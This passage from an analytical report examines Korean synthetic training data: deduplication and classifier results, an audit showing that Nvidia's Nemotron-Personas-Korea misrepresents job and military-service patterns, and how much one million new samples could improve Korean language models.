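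Stricter deduplication raised scores with all four classifiers on the two tests where the models clearly beat chance. The average score rose from 60.7 to 64.5 on choosing a cause or effect, and from 48.2 to 50.7 on choosing how a passage continues. Many of the nine tests were too hard for such small models, which scored about as well as guessing on them.

The evidence for the choice of quality classifier is much weaker. The team chose version 2, which used random web pages as its bad examples, because it had the highest average score. Most of its lead came from one test, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. The table gives plain averages of the published scores for the models with stricter deduplication.

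| Classifier | Synthetic share of good examples | All nine tests | Without the sentiment test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Version 1 | 30% | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Version 2 | 30% | 41.1 | 36.5 |
| Version 3 | 41% | 38.8 | 35.7 |
| Version 4 | 41% | 38.8 | 37.0 |

Without the sentiment test, version 2 comes third. The team also concluded that classifiers trained with more synthetic examples were worse, but version 4's result contradicts this without that test. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. All eight models used some quality filter, so the experiment can't show how much better filtering is than no filtering.

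The deduplication result is also limited because every model had 40 billion tokens to train on, whatever the deduplication setting. A developer who discards 70% of a small collection may run out of text and have to repeat what is left, which would bring back some of the duplication.

Kang and colleagues also compared models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Their web pages were unfiltered, so part of the gain from rephrased text probably came from cleaning up bad pages. A developer who starts with well-filtered pages should expect a smaller gain. The researchers also found that text generated by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but using a model with 70 billion brought no further improvement.

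The joint lab could run a similar test before it releases anything. It could train one copy of a small Nemotron model on 100,000 filtered samples and another on 100,000 unfiltered samples of the same total length, then repeat both runs several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. Starting with a model that already has some Korean ability would avoid most of the near-random scores that made KORMo's comparison hard to interpret. Korean readers would also have to judge the models' Korean writing to show whether the filter had removed the casual and personal language that the lab needs to keep.

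## What did Nvidia's earlier Korean dataset get right and wrong?

Nvidia published an earlier free Korean dataset, Nemotron-Personas-Korea, on 20 April 2026. It contains descriptions of invented Korean adults, called personas, which developers put into prompts to vary what a model writes. The dataset matches official figures closely on age, sex, region and names. But it often gives people the wrong jobs, and it has very few of the young men who should be doing military service.

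### One million people, seven descriptions each

Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice-president, presented the dataset in Seoul as "7 million fully synthetic personas", according to Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA to Support Korean AI Ecosystem"...Sharing Nemotron Expertise*. The launch article on Hugging Face explains that the dataset has one million records, each covering one invented person, with seven personas per record. The personas are short texts about the person's work, family, sport, arts, travel, food and life in general. Each record also has 12 fields for facts such as age and district, and six for background, skills and interests.

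A larger edition, *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, followed three days later, with ten texts for each person. Nvidia's dataset card, which describes the edition's contents and limits, lists 10 million personas in one million records. That is three million more personas than before, with no increase in the number of people. Both editions have 118 surnames and about 21,400 given names, so they probably describe the same population. The ten million texts contain 1.7 billion tokens, an average of 170 each, or about a paragraph.

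If the joint lab counted its samples the same way, it could reach a million with about 143,000 invented people and seven texts about each. Seven texts about one nurse in Busan repeat her age, job and home town, so they add less variety than texts about seven different people. To judge the release, developers will need to know how many separate records it has.

The licence is one of the dataset's strengths. Nvidia released the original edition under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use as long as users credit the source. A Korean company can therefore use it to train a product, which the terms of *Privasis* would forbid.

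### How Nvidia built it

Nvidia started with public statistics. The Korean Statistical Information Service (KOSIS) supplied population, work and leisure figures, and the Supreme Court supplied names by sex and year of birth. Nvidia also used health check-up records from the National Health Insurance Service and a food survey from the Korea Rural Economic Institute. Naver Cloud contributed seed data and advice.

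A program called a probabilistic graphical model then chose each person's details. It stores tables of probabilities and a diagram of which details depend on which others. Nvidia has not published the Korean model, but it has released a general toolkit for building such models. 안 (2026), in *Nemotron-Personas와 한국 synthetic population*, a set of slides from a Seoul National University lab, gives an example of how the toolkit works:

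1. The program picks a region according to each region's share of the population.
2. It picks a sex, using the shares of men and women in that region.
3. It picks an age band, using the figures for that sex in that region, and then an exact age.
4. It picks a marital status, an education level and a field of study, using the figures for people of that sex and age.

In symbols, with the bar meaning "given", the first three steps are:

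P(region, sex, age band) = P(region) × P(sex | region) × P(age band | region, sex)

These steps lose nothing, because each choice takes all the earlier ones into account. The fourth step does lose information, because it makes education depend on sex and age but not on region, so a 30-year-old woman in a farming county would be as likely to have a degree as one in Seoul. Nvidia's Korean model evidently has some link between education and region, since 45.1% of its Seoul residents have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 32.9% nationally. The designer of such a model has to decide which links to include, and the program cannot reproduce any that are left out.

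Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, wrote the text. It first used the chosen details to describe the person's background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. It then used both the details and the descriptions to write the personas.

Nvidia ran the process with NeMo Data Designer, the software whose filters Greco and colleagues describe. A user defines a dataset as a set of columns, some filled by random draws and others by a language model. If the prompt for one column refers to a person's age, the software draws the age before filling that column. The user can inspect a small sample and change the instructions before the full run.

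Drawing the details first avoids the sameness that results when a model chooses them, and it can reproduce real patterns. In Nvidia's extended edition, 73% of people aged 80 and over have only elementary schooling or none, which reflects how recently Korea expanded its schools. The most common full name is Kim Young-sook, as in real Korean surveys.

### Correct totals, wrong combinations

A marginal distribution describes one characteristic, such as the share of workers who are women or the share who operate machines. A joint distribution describes combinations of characteristics, such as the share of workers who are women and operate machines. A dataset can match every marginal distribution and still get the joint distribution wrong, as in this invented example with 100 workers.

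| | Real men | Real women | Synthetic men | Synthetic women | Total in each version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine operators | 18 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Other workers | 32 | 48 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both versions have 50 women and 20 machine operators. But only 10% of the real operators are women, compared with half of the synthetic ones.

Statisticians can measure the strength of such a link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two characteristics are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as possible. For n people in a table with r rows and c columns:

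V = √(χ² / (n × the smaller of r − 1 and c − 1))

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the table is from one with no link. For each cell, you subtract the number expected with no link from the actual number, square the result and divide by the expected number, then add up the results for all the cells. With no link, the real table would have 10, 10, 40 and 40 workers in its four cells. Each actual number differs by 8, so χ² is 64/10 + 64/10 + 64/40 + 64/40 = 16. V is √(16/100) = 0.4 for the real workers and 0 for the synthetic ones.

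### The KAIST audit

In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), KAIST researcher Joonhyung Bae checked all one million records against official Korean data. Bae declares no funding or competing interests for the work.

The dataset's marginal distributions are mostly very accurate. The balance of men and women is almost exact, the age distribution is very close, and the provinces' shares of the population are off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Education is less accurate, as the share of people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree is 7.1 percentage points too high. In every province the dataset also has too many men aged exactly 99, while some ages between 90 and 97 have none.

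For the joint distributions, Bae calculated V, corrected for table size, for six chosen combinations in both the dataset and a reference. Bae divided the dataset's V by the reference V and flagged any result below 0.7, meaning that the dataset had kept less than 70% of the real link. This threshold is a rule of thumb, not a test of statistical significance.

| Combination | Reference | V, dataset | V, reference | Ratio |
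|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex and occupation | KOSIS employment figures, 2025 | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | Survey of university graduates, 2018 | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | Conscription figures, 2024 | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and being in the workforce | KOSIS workforce figures, 2025 | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Sex, birth year and first name | Supreme Court names | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
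| Sex and marital status | KOSIS marital figures, 2024 | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

Bae had no suitable official table for military service or names, so he or she worked out the reference values from known rates and rules. Bae chose names and marital status in advance as combinations the dataset should get right. If these had failed, the audit's method would have been suspect.

They passed, and the names are especially convincing. Old-fashioned names such as Yeong-ja and Sun-ja belong to 14% of the people born before 1950 but only 0.25% of those born from 1990 to 2007. Bae took the names from the written personas, so Gemma evidently kept the names it received.

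The workforce figures also passed, but they contain large errors. The dataset puts 61% of men aged 19 to 29 in the workforce, compared with 45% in the official figures. Among people aged 60 and over, it puts 44% of men in the workforce instead of 58%, and 28% of women instead of 41%. V did not detect these errors because it measures the strength of a link, not whether its pattern is correct. Part of the shortfall among older people may arise because Bae counts job-seekers as outside the workforce, while official statistics include them. That cannot explain the excess among young men, because it lowers the dataset's figures.

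#### Sex and occupation

Korean men and women tend to do different jobs, but the dataset greatly understates the differences. The table shows the percentage of women in six of the nine main occupation groups.

| Occupation group | Official figures | Dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Professionals | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Craft workers | 11.1% | 24.9% |
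| Machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Elementary occupations, such as cleaning | 51.4% | 42.7% |

In the dataset, women's share of managers, craft workers and machine operators is two to three times the real figure, and their share of clerical and elementary jobs is too low.

These percentages depend on how one sorts the dataset's 2,120 job titles into official groups. Bae first used a program with fixed rules. Three language models then sorted a sample of 757 titles, and all three agreed with the program on only 53%. Bae then checked the same 757 titles by hand. One correction affected 28,754 security guards. The program and all three models had put them in service work, but the official classification puts them in elementary occupations.

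With the corrected titles, the ratio rose from 0.58 to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold. The job classification therefore determines whether the result for sex and occupation falls above or below the threshold. The general finding still holds with the corrected titles, because the link is more than a quarter weaker than in reality and women are still overrepresented among managers, craft workers and machine operators.

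Bae also changed up to 20% of the job codes at random, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 in all 100 trials. This is weak support for the finding, because random errors weaken a link and so would be expected only to lower the ratio. The hand-checked result is probably the better estimate, although Bae did the checking alone and could see the earlier answers. An independent check by a second person would make it more reliable.

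#### Military service

Nearly all able-bodied South Korean men have to serve in the military, and most do so in their early twenties. Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are serving at any time. In the dataset, only 1.13% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, compared with 1.70% of men aged 31 to 35.

Bae treats the comparison as rough because the age bands differ, but that difference cannot account for the gap. Even if no men aged 23 to 25 were serving, a rate of 26% at ages 19 to 22 would average out at about 15% over all seven years (26 × 4/7), 13 times the dataset's figure.

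The dataset also records only whether someone is on active duty. Korea distinguishes six military statuses, including reservist and exempt, and about 60% of men in their thirties are reservists. A developer who wants to create a reserve-training notice cannot tell from the military field who should receive it.

#### Degrees and jobs

Of the six links, the one between field of study and occupation is the weakest relative to its reference data. For this link, Bae compared the dataset with a survey of 11,823 graduates of four-year universities.

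| Field of study | Occupation group | Graduate survey | Dataset |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Engineering, manufacturing, construction | Professional | 53.1% | 29.7% |
| Engineering, manufacturing, construction | Clerical | 19.1% | 44.3% |
| Engineering, manufacturing, construction | Machine operation | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Information technology | Professional | 65.3% | 25.9% |
| Education | Professional | 83.0% | 40.2% |
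| Health and welfare | Professional | 79.5% | 44.3% |

In the dataset, engineering graduates are only slightly more likely to operate machinery than arts or humanities graduates (3.8% compared with 2.8%). In the survey, the figures are 18.1% and 3.3%.

The survey covers people less than two years after graduation, while the dataset includes graduates of all ages, and careers change. But when Bae looked only at university graduates aged 23 to 26, the gap for engineers in machine operation stayed the same and the gaps for education, technology and health graduates grew. The survey is also eight years older than the dataset, but the share of education graduates in professional jobs is unlikely to have halved since 2018.

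### The assumption behind the wrong jobs

Nvidia itself disclosed the likely source of the occupation faults. According to the dataset card, the model assumes that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a person's job independently, and it leaves out interactions such as the combined effect of sex and field. Nvidia attributes such assumptions to gaps in public data and the practical limits of the graphical model.

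Sex does have some effect on jobs in the dataset, since women's share of workers differs between occupation groups. But combining separate influences can weaken each of them. Among the real workers in the invented example, 36% of men and 4% of women operate machines. If a program draws half of all jobs from a table based on sex and half from a table based on education, and education is unrelated to sex, the second table gives men and women the same 20% chance of operating a machine. Then 28% of men and 12% of women become machine operators, and V falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The total number of operators stays the same, so a check of the marginal distribution would not detect the problem.

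Nobody outside Nvidia knows whether its program combines the influences in this way. Bae lists three possible causes of the flattened sex differences: a deliberate design choice, Gemma's tendencies, and the default settings of NeMo Data Designer. Gemma seems the least likely cause, because it apparently received each person's occupation as input rather than generating it. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing the model's diagram and a sample of its generation logs. The military figures may have a different cause, since military service is not a factor in the disclosed assumption.

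The same flattening appears in Nvidia's American personas, where the share of women among construction labourers is 46.5 percentage points too high. This suggests a problem with the shared method and not only with Korean statistics. Results for other countries vary. The French dataset had no flagged occupations, but it has only eight job titles, too few for many errors to show.

Nvidia deserves credit for the card's disclosure, because Bae could see from it which combinations to check. The launch article on Hugging Face is less careful, and its claim that "every persona is demographically accurate" is hard to reconcile with the card. Bae recommends that dataset cards include separate, machine-readable lists of the figures the makers sampled from and the combinations they checked.

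### Personas as survey respondents

Some researchers use personas in place of people in surveys. Kim and Cho (2026) tested this with Nvidia's Korean dataset in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. (Kim is Howard Kim of Seoul Cyber University, not the head of the joint lab.) They had two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE, each answer a questionnaire as about 8,000 of the personas. They then compared the answers with a national survey of 8,693 people about their use of media and AI.

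Across eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had used generative AI, Gemini's results for 2024 were off by an average of 17.0 percentage points and K-EXAONE's by 13.8. The models got the order of the activities, from common to rare, roughly right but got the percentages wrong. Gemini greatly underestimated how many older people did these activities, and its figure for video streaming use among people in their sixties was 64 points too low.

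These errors are weak evidence about the accuracy of the dataset's demographics. Kim and Cho matched the personas to the survey by age and sex, and much of the error came from how the models answered. One survey question was about short videos on an "OTT service", a term Koreans associate with subscriptions such as Netflix. When the researchers replaced the term with YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's answers reporting short-video use rose from 32% to 77% with the same personas.

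Kim and Cho also tried correcting the results with answers from about 2,600 real people. This cut the average error for groups defined by age and sex to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for K-EXAONE, but using the real answers alone gave an error of 3.6. The corrected personas did better mainly when there were fewer than a few hundred real answers, and then only slightly.

### Who has used it

Jie reports that, according to Kim Hyun-woo of Nvidia, the dataset had about 140,000 downloads by November and LG AI Research used it in developing K-EXAONE 2.5. Kim is an interested party, since he is from Nvidia and a Hyunwoo Kim is listed as an author on the launch article on Hugging Face. Automated downloads may also inflate the download count.

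It is unclear how the personas affected LG's model. LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5 on 9 November, the day before Kim spoke. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) describes it as a test model that LG made by training its August model for eight more weeks. LG says this raised a combined score on 24 measures by more than 70%, with particular progress in agent tasks. The report does not mention personas, so there is no basis for crediting them with any of the gain. Kim also did not say whether LG used them during those eight weeks or earlier.

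Other accounts of LG's work with Nvidia are no more specific. Nvidia writes that LG used "Nemotron open datasets" to support EXAONE. Asia Business Daily's *LG and NVIDIA Join Forces to Develop Next-Generation AI Models* reports the same for a series of models up to EXAONE 4.5, which came out in early April. LG must have used other Nemotron data for those models, because Nvidia had not yet released the Korean personas.

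LG could have used the personas to generate examples of tool use, as Nvidia does. According to 안, Nvidia has a language model invent tasks that a given persona might want done, and an agent then carries them out with software tools. Nvidia reports producing about 1.5 million varied examples this way. Personas broaden the range of tasks because, for example, a retired farmer and a hospital administrator need different things from an agent. Korean tool-use data are especially scarce, and this method would suit a model that LG wanted to improve at agent tasks.

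Digital Today (2026) reports another concern, that Nvidia's free data and models will tie Korean developers to its hardware.

### When the faults matter

The faults matter most to anyone who treats the invented people as a sample of Koreans. A researcher who used them to estimate the share of female managers would get about twice the real figure. Bae advises against using the dataset for statistics on jobs, graduates' careers or military service, and recommends real surveys for estimating Koreans' opinions.

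These flaws matter much less to a developer who needs varied prompts. For example, the dataset has too many women who operate machines, but this makes little difference when generating a million different restaurant enquiries. Bae considers the dataset suitable for this kind of task and for adapting language models to Korean. In a small test, training on it changed a model's measured social biases less than training on Korean or English Wikipedia text did. Bae regards this as weak evidence, since longer training could have a larger effect.

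Whether it is a fault that the dataset understates sex differences depends on its purpose. Nvidia wants it both to reflect the real population and to reduce bias in models, and here those aims conflict. A model trained on stories in which three in ten machine operators are women may be less likely to assume that an operator is a man. Giving engineering graduates clerical jobs or leaving out conscripts has no such benefit.

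The launch article encourages developers to look for "highly specific slices" of the population, such as health workers on the island of Jeju. But 89,215 of the million people are in groups of four or fewer who share the same sex, age band, province, education and occupation. An agent developer who picks one of these groups may get only people whose details are not typical of anyone.

The personas could give the joint lab good names, ages and home towns for documents such as the clinic letter to Park Yeong-suk, but the lab would need to correct them before using them for job applications, payslips or letters from the army. The lab could fix the balance of men and women by changing how often it draws each persona. Among machine operators, it would give each woman a weight of 0.33 (9.7/29.3) and each man a weight of 1.28 (90.3/70.7). Reweighting would not work as well for conscripts, because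 the dataset has so few that the same young men would appear repeatedly. The lab would have to generate new ones, with ages drawn from conscription figures and a separate field for each man's service status.

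## How much could one million samples improve a Korean model?

According to Jie, Kim cautioned that the first million samples will not close the language gap. This is probably true for pretraining, where a million documents would be a tiny part of the data. In post-training, however, developers have noticeably changed models with far fewer examples, mostly on narrow tasks.

### A million documents in tokens

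If each sample is a 500-word document, close to the average length in *Privasis*, a million samples would hold half a billion words. Developers measure training data in tokens. Korean words have few characters because each character is a syllable. The sentence about going to the hospital in the discussion of filtering averages 3.5 characters per word, counting spaces. *CHERRY* (2026), about a Korean model, gives roughly 1.5 characters per token for that model's tokenizer. At these rates, a 500-word document would contain about 1,170 tokens (500 × 3.5 / 1.5), and a million documents about 1.2 billion.

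| Training data | Tokens | Size of the million documents in comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solar Open, all pretraining | 19.7 trillion | 0.006% |
| Motif 3, all pretraining | 12.5 trillion | 0.010% |
| A.X K2, all pretraining | 8.2 trillion | 0.015% |
| A.X K2, Korean only (estimate) | 1.2 trillion | 0.1% |
| Solar Open, specialised Korean and English text | 0.4 trillion | 0.3% |

The last row is the text on finance, law and medicine that Upstage curated by hand. Even if all the lab's documents were about those subjects, they would add little to it. The tokenizers differ too little to matter here. *Motif 3* reports that its model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion in any of the other tokenizers it compares, which would make the lab's share even smaller.

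The million documents would have to average about 5,000 words each to equal 1% of the Korean text in A.X K2. A developer could instead repeat the 500-word documents ten times, but that would add no new content.

These percentages are less informative about kinds of text that are almost absent from existing collections. If letters from public health centres made up one token in 10,000 of A.X K2's Korean text, for example, SK Telecom would have about 120 million tokens of them. A million new letters would contain ten times as many tokens. Pretraining on them could improve the letters the model writes without visibly affecting its general Korean.

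Post-training sets are much smaller, so a million samples would be a large addition even to Upstage's or SK Telecom's. The samples' length would depend on their content. In the *A.X K1 Technical Report*'s tokenizer tests, general Korean samples averaged 527 tokens, mathematics samples 813 and reasoning samples 5,520. A million samples of these lengths would come to about 0.5 billion, 0.8 billion and 5.5 billion tokens.

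A token total can also include material of little use for training. NVIDIA says its *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* dataset has about 1.4 billion tokens, but only about 450 million of them are in the personas themselves.

### What smaller sets have done

Nvidia has published results for several sets of post-training data made with its NeMo Data Designer software. The table gives three that Greco and colleagues report. JSON is a strict format that programs use to exchange data.

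| Skill | Training examples | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Following a JSON specification | 9,949 | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| Writing database queries | 96,500 | 26.8% | 41.8% |
| Answering questions about long illustrated documents | 11.4 million | 26.3% | 59.0% |

The trained model scored higher on database queries than GPT-OSS-120B, which got 38.3%. But these are successes the software's maker chose to publish. The gain on long documents also has several causes, because Nvidia combined new data with reinforcement learning over successive rounds.

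The choice of examples often matters more than their number. Greco and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which a training set's composition and quality could matter more than its volume. In Korean experiments by Son and colleagues in 2025, training sets of equal size produced very different scores. In 2026, the *Privasis* team needed only tens of thousands of examples to make a small model much better at removing private details.

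Training data teaches a model form more easily than meaning. The security company CrowdStrike trained a Nemotron model on queries written by its analysts, paired with model-generated descriptions. Greco and colleagues report that 96% of the trained model's queries were valid, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained model scored only 2.50 out of 5 for meaning, though still above Claude's 2.35. Sample letters in Korean could similarly teach a model the right layout and sentence endings without teaching it what a health centre does.

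Returns can also diminish quickly. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2025) trained its own tsuzumi 2 and Google's Gemma-2 27B on varying numbers of examples, then tested them on a national financial-planning exam.

| Training examples | tsuzumi 2 | Gemma-2 27B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1,900 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The first 200 examples raised tsuzumi 2's score by 16 points, or 8 points per hundred examples. The last 1,400 raised it by 7 points, or half a point per hundred. Gemma improved more steadily, but with 1,900 examples it still scored lower than tsuzumi 2 did with 200. NTT credits tsuzumi 2's result to extra financial knowledge as well as the examples, so what a model knows before post-training makes a large difference.

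### NTT DATA's legal questions

NTT DATA, NTT's IT services company, used Nvidia's Japanese personas to expand 450 Japanese legal examples into more than 138,000. After training on this data, the tsuzumi 2 model answered 79.3% of a set of legal questions correctly, up from 15.3%.

Greco and colleagues take these figures from a February 2026 article by Jennings, Fujita and others on Nvidia's Hugging Face page. Two of its writers, Yev Meyer and Dane Corneil, also worked on the later paper, so the paper does not independently confirm the figures. A summary of the article, *From Scarcity to Scale*, describes the test as measuring accuracy with legal documents. Greco and colleagues do not give the number or format of the questions, or explain how they were related to the 450 originals.

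The starting score was lower than the roughly 25% that guessing would get on a multiple-choice test with four options. The questions therefore probably required written answers, or the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected form. In either case, some of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer rather than from learning law.

According to the summary, the training also eliminated hallucinations. That claim is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 20.7%, unless the remaining errors were all omissions, refusals or misreadings. GamesBeat's *Japanese companies embrace Nvidia Nemotron open models* reported in July 2026 that NTT DATA's work had improved accuracy on Japanese legal material, but its source was a press briefing by an Nvidia vice-president.

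A narrow task gains more than general ability, partly because the same few laws and types of question come up repeatedly, so each training example is relevant to many test questions. The answers also probably follow a fixed pattern, which a model can learn quickly. Finally, tsuzumi 2 could already write Japanese, and the 138,000 examples taught it to apply that ability to one task. According to *tsuzumi*, NTT trained the 28.6-billion-parameter model on more than 10 trillion tokens, with a strong emphasis on good Japanese text.

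NTT DATA reportedly found that it could skip continued pretraining, an intermediate stage that trains an existing model further on a large body of text from one field. That would be a real saving for a Korean company with a similar task. But if each task took as many samples as NTT DATA's did, a million would cover only about seven tasks. Spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, they would provide 1,000 samples for each, and users would still ask about many things the samples didn't cover.

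Developers have used more data to teach broader skills. Nvidia trained a 9-billion-parameter Japanese Nemotron model on a tool-use dataset of 4 billion tokens. Greco and colleagues report that this model ranked first among those with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Nejumi, a Japanese leaderboard. A million Korean tool-use records would contain more tokens than that dataset if they were as long as SK Telecom's reasoning samples, while a million 500-word letters would contain less than a third as many as the dataset.

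### How good models already are at Korean

The room for improvement depends on the model and the skill. LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, a model with 750 billion parameters, in July 2026. The scores below come from its model card and from *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026).

| Korean test | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Chinese models |
|---|---:|---|
| Professional qualification exams (KMMLU-Pro) | 69.1 | Qwen3.5, 77.4; DeepSeek V4 Pro, 80.5 |
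| Understanding long texts (Ko-LongBench) | 89.6 | GLM-5.1, 83.6 |

LG's model is 11.4 points behind DeepSeek's on professional knowledge but ahead of GLM-5.1 on long texts. LG also reports that its model averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, higher than the three Chinese models it was compared with. None of these comparisons includes the strongest American models.

On CLIcK, the test of Korean culture and language, SK Telecom's A.X K1 was slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.1 and about level with GLM-4.6 when it answered without written reasoning. On three tests of professional and academic knowledge, it was behind both. These scores date from January, and all three developers have released newer models since. Still, the scores suggest that Korean developers are less far behind in culture than in professional knowledge.

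Smaller models, such as those the KORMo team compared, have more room to improve, and developers often choose them because they are cheap to run. NVIDIA has published a Japanese tutorial on using persona-based synthetic data to improve a small model's common-sense reasoning. Doing something similar with Korean data is a more realistic aim than overtaking DeepSeek on professional exams.

Broad improvement usually takes much more than a new dataset. LG more than tripled the number of parameters between its first model for the state project and K-EXAONE 2.0, and the average score on 24 tests rose from 63.3 to 70.1. LG reported a rise of more than 70% for K-EXAONE 2.5, but this can't refer to the same average on the same scale, because a 70% increase from 70.1 would be 119 out of 100. The individual scores that 황 reports for K-EXAONE 2.5 are for office automation, web search and programming,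 so they don't show whether its Korean improved.

All these tests miss some of the problems Kim wants to fix, because a model could answer every multiple-choice question correctly and still address a grandmother in casual speech.

### What carries over from English

A model trained in several languages can often use in one language what it learned in another, which is called transfer. If a model has learned from English text how to solve an equation, it doesn't have to learn algebra again from Korean text. It only needs enough Korean to understand the question and word the answer.

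A calculation shows why this matters for new Korean data. Let K be the number of Korean tokens a model has on some subject, E the number of English tokens, and t the value of an English token as a fraction of a Korean one. The model has the equivalent of K + tE Korean tokens. Suppose it has 1 billion Korean tokens and 100 billion English ones, and a developer adds another 1 billion Korean tokens.

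| Value of an English token, t | Korean equivalent before | Korean equivalent after | Increase |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 51 billion | 52 billion | 2% |
| 0.05 | 6 billion | 7 billion | 17% |
| 0 | 1 billion | 2 billion | 100% |

The values of t are invented, and real values would vary with the model and the amount of text. But mathematics and code should be near the top of the table, which fits the good results Son and colleagues got on Korean mathematics with mostly English reasoning. Speech levels belong at the bottom because English text doesn't contain the difference between *wayo* and *omnida*.

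Transfer can be partial even between similar skills. The 9,949 JSON examples also raised the Nemotron model's score on a test of several other data formats from 64.5% to 72.1%. However, the model remained weakest in TOML and XML, which the examples did not include.

A model can learn facts about Korea from text in other languages only if that text contains them. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) describes a test in which models had to answer Korean questions from memory after fine-tuning. Llama-2 and Gemma, which were pretrained on little Korean text, often made up answers. The researchers concluded that factual accuracy in Korean requires much more Korean pretraining data than those models had. But Polyglot-Ko, which was trained mainly on Korean, had the same problem, so Korean text alone was not enough. All three models are also old.

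Law is harder to place because much of legal reasoning is similar everywhere, such as checking whether the facts of a case meet each condition of a rule, but the rules differ between countries. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 3,464 true-or-false items from the Japanese bar exam. Some of the models were Japanese specialists, but proprietary models with reasoning switched on did best. So general ability and whatever Japanese law those models had learned in training counted for more than specialisation in Japanese.

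The models also scored higher on constitutional questions than on questions about the Civil Code or Penal Code, possibly because constitutional principles are more alike across countries. If Korean law follows the same pattern, new samples would help most with detailed rules that have no foreign counterpart, such as those protecting a tenant's *jeonse* deposit. For questions about current law, letting the model look up the statute might work better than training it on documents that will go out of date.

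### A fair test

Greco and colleagues warn that a dataset can meet its specification and still fail to improve a model. To test whether the data helps, the joint lab could extend the comparison of filtered and unfiltered samples to other kinds of data. A model of about 8 billion parameters would be suitable.

| Version of the model | Additional training data |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Existing Korean | Korean post-training data that developers can already get |
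| Translated | English samples of the same kinds, translated into Korean |
| Unfiltered | A random selection from everything the lab generated, before filtering |
| New | The samples the lab plans to release |

Comparing the trained model with the original shows whether training helped at all, and the comparison with existing Korean data shows whether the new samples are better than what developers already have. The other two comparisons test Kim's concerns about translation and poor filtering.

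Besides keeping the number of tokens equal, the lab should have the same language model write the answers in the new, unfiltered and translated datasets. Otherwise the new data might give better results only because a more capable model wrote the answers. The lab should also use separate practice questions to choose the best learning rate for each dataset, since the rate strongly affected Chen and colleagues' comparison of native and translated data.

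A search for identical sentences can miss test questions in the training data, because the model that generates the data may have been trained on a published exam and may reproduce its questions in different words. Comparing embeddings would find some of these paraphrases, but the safest test would use new questions that Koreans write after the data are finished and keep private until the results are in.

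The seed data used for training and testing also need to be separate. If the lab generates 300 training samples from a rule about rental deposits and then tests the model on that rule, a good score shows only that the model learned the rule. With 450 legal examples, the lab could generate training data from 400 and write test questions from the other 50. The results would then show whether the model had improved on law it was not trained on.

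Greco and colleagues report that early Nemotron models' accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points when the same questions came with different instructions. A Korean test should therefore include several versions of each question, some in casual speech and some in polite speech.

Detecting a small difference takes many questions. Suppose the new and translated versions answer the same 1,000 questions. Only the new version is right on 60, only the translated version is right on 40, and they do equally well on the rest. The new version therefore leads by 20 questions, or 2 percentage points. If the two were equally good, the 100 questions on which they differ would split by chance, and the standard deviation of the lead would be √100, or 10 questions. A gap of at least 20 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. KITE's 100 native instructions would be far too few to detect a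 difference of this size.

The Korean readers who judge the writing could compare two answers to the same request without knowing which version of the model wrote each. They could judge accuracy, naturalness and speech level separately, because a fluent answer can hide a mistake. The readers should include older people and people from outside Seoul, who may notice different faults. The lab should also test English, mathematics and code, in case training on Korean letters has made the model worse at them.

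The lab could repeat the test with 10,000, 100,000 and a million of the new samples. If the scores stopped rising at 100,000, the lab would do better to look for subjects and types of document that the first batch had missed than to pay for a larger second batch of the same kind.

Training would take about two and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Each run requires about six calculations for each parameter and token, so a run with 8 billion parameters and 1.2 billion tokens needs about 5.8 × 10^19 calculations. One H100 performing 400 trillion calculations a second would finish it in 40 hours, and there would be 12 runs, three for each of the four datasets. Recruiting the readers and writing 1,000 good questions would take much longer.

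## Who gains if Nvidia helps to supply Korea's training data?

Small Korean developers and university researchers would probably gain most from the joint lab's release, because they have the least Korean data now. Nvidia would gain too, since companies that train more models buy more processors. Critics argue that free data from Nvidia will also make Korea more dependent on the company. Text creates little dependence of that kind, but Nvidia's software and hardware create much more, and the Korean government plans to buy another 10,000 Nvidia processors in 2027.

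### The case for sharing

Kim wants the data to serve Korean developers, including those who never use Nvidia's models. Jie quotes him as saying that "Nemotron is just one of the trees in the forest" and that a healthy forest needs different kinds of trees.

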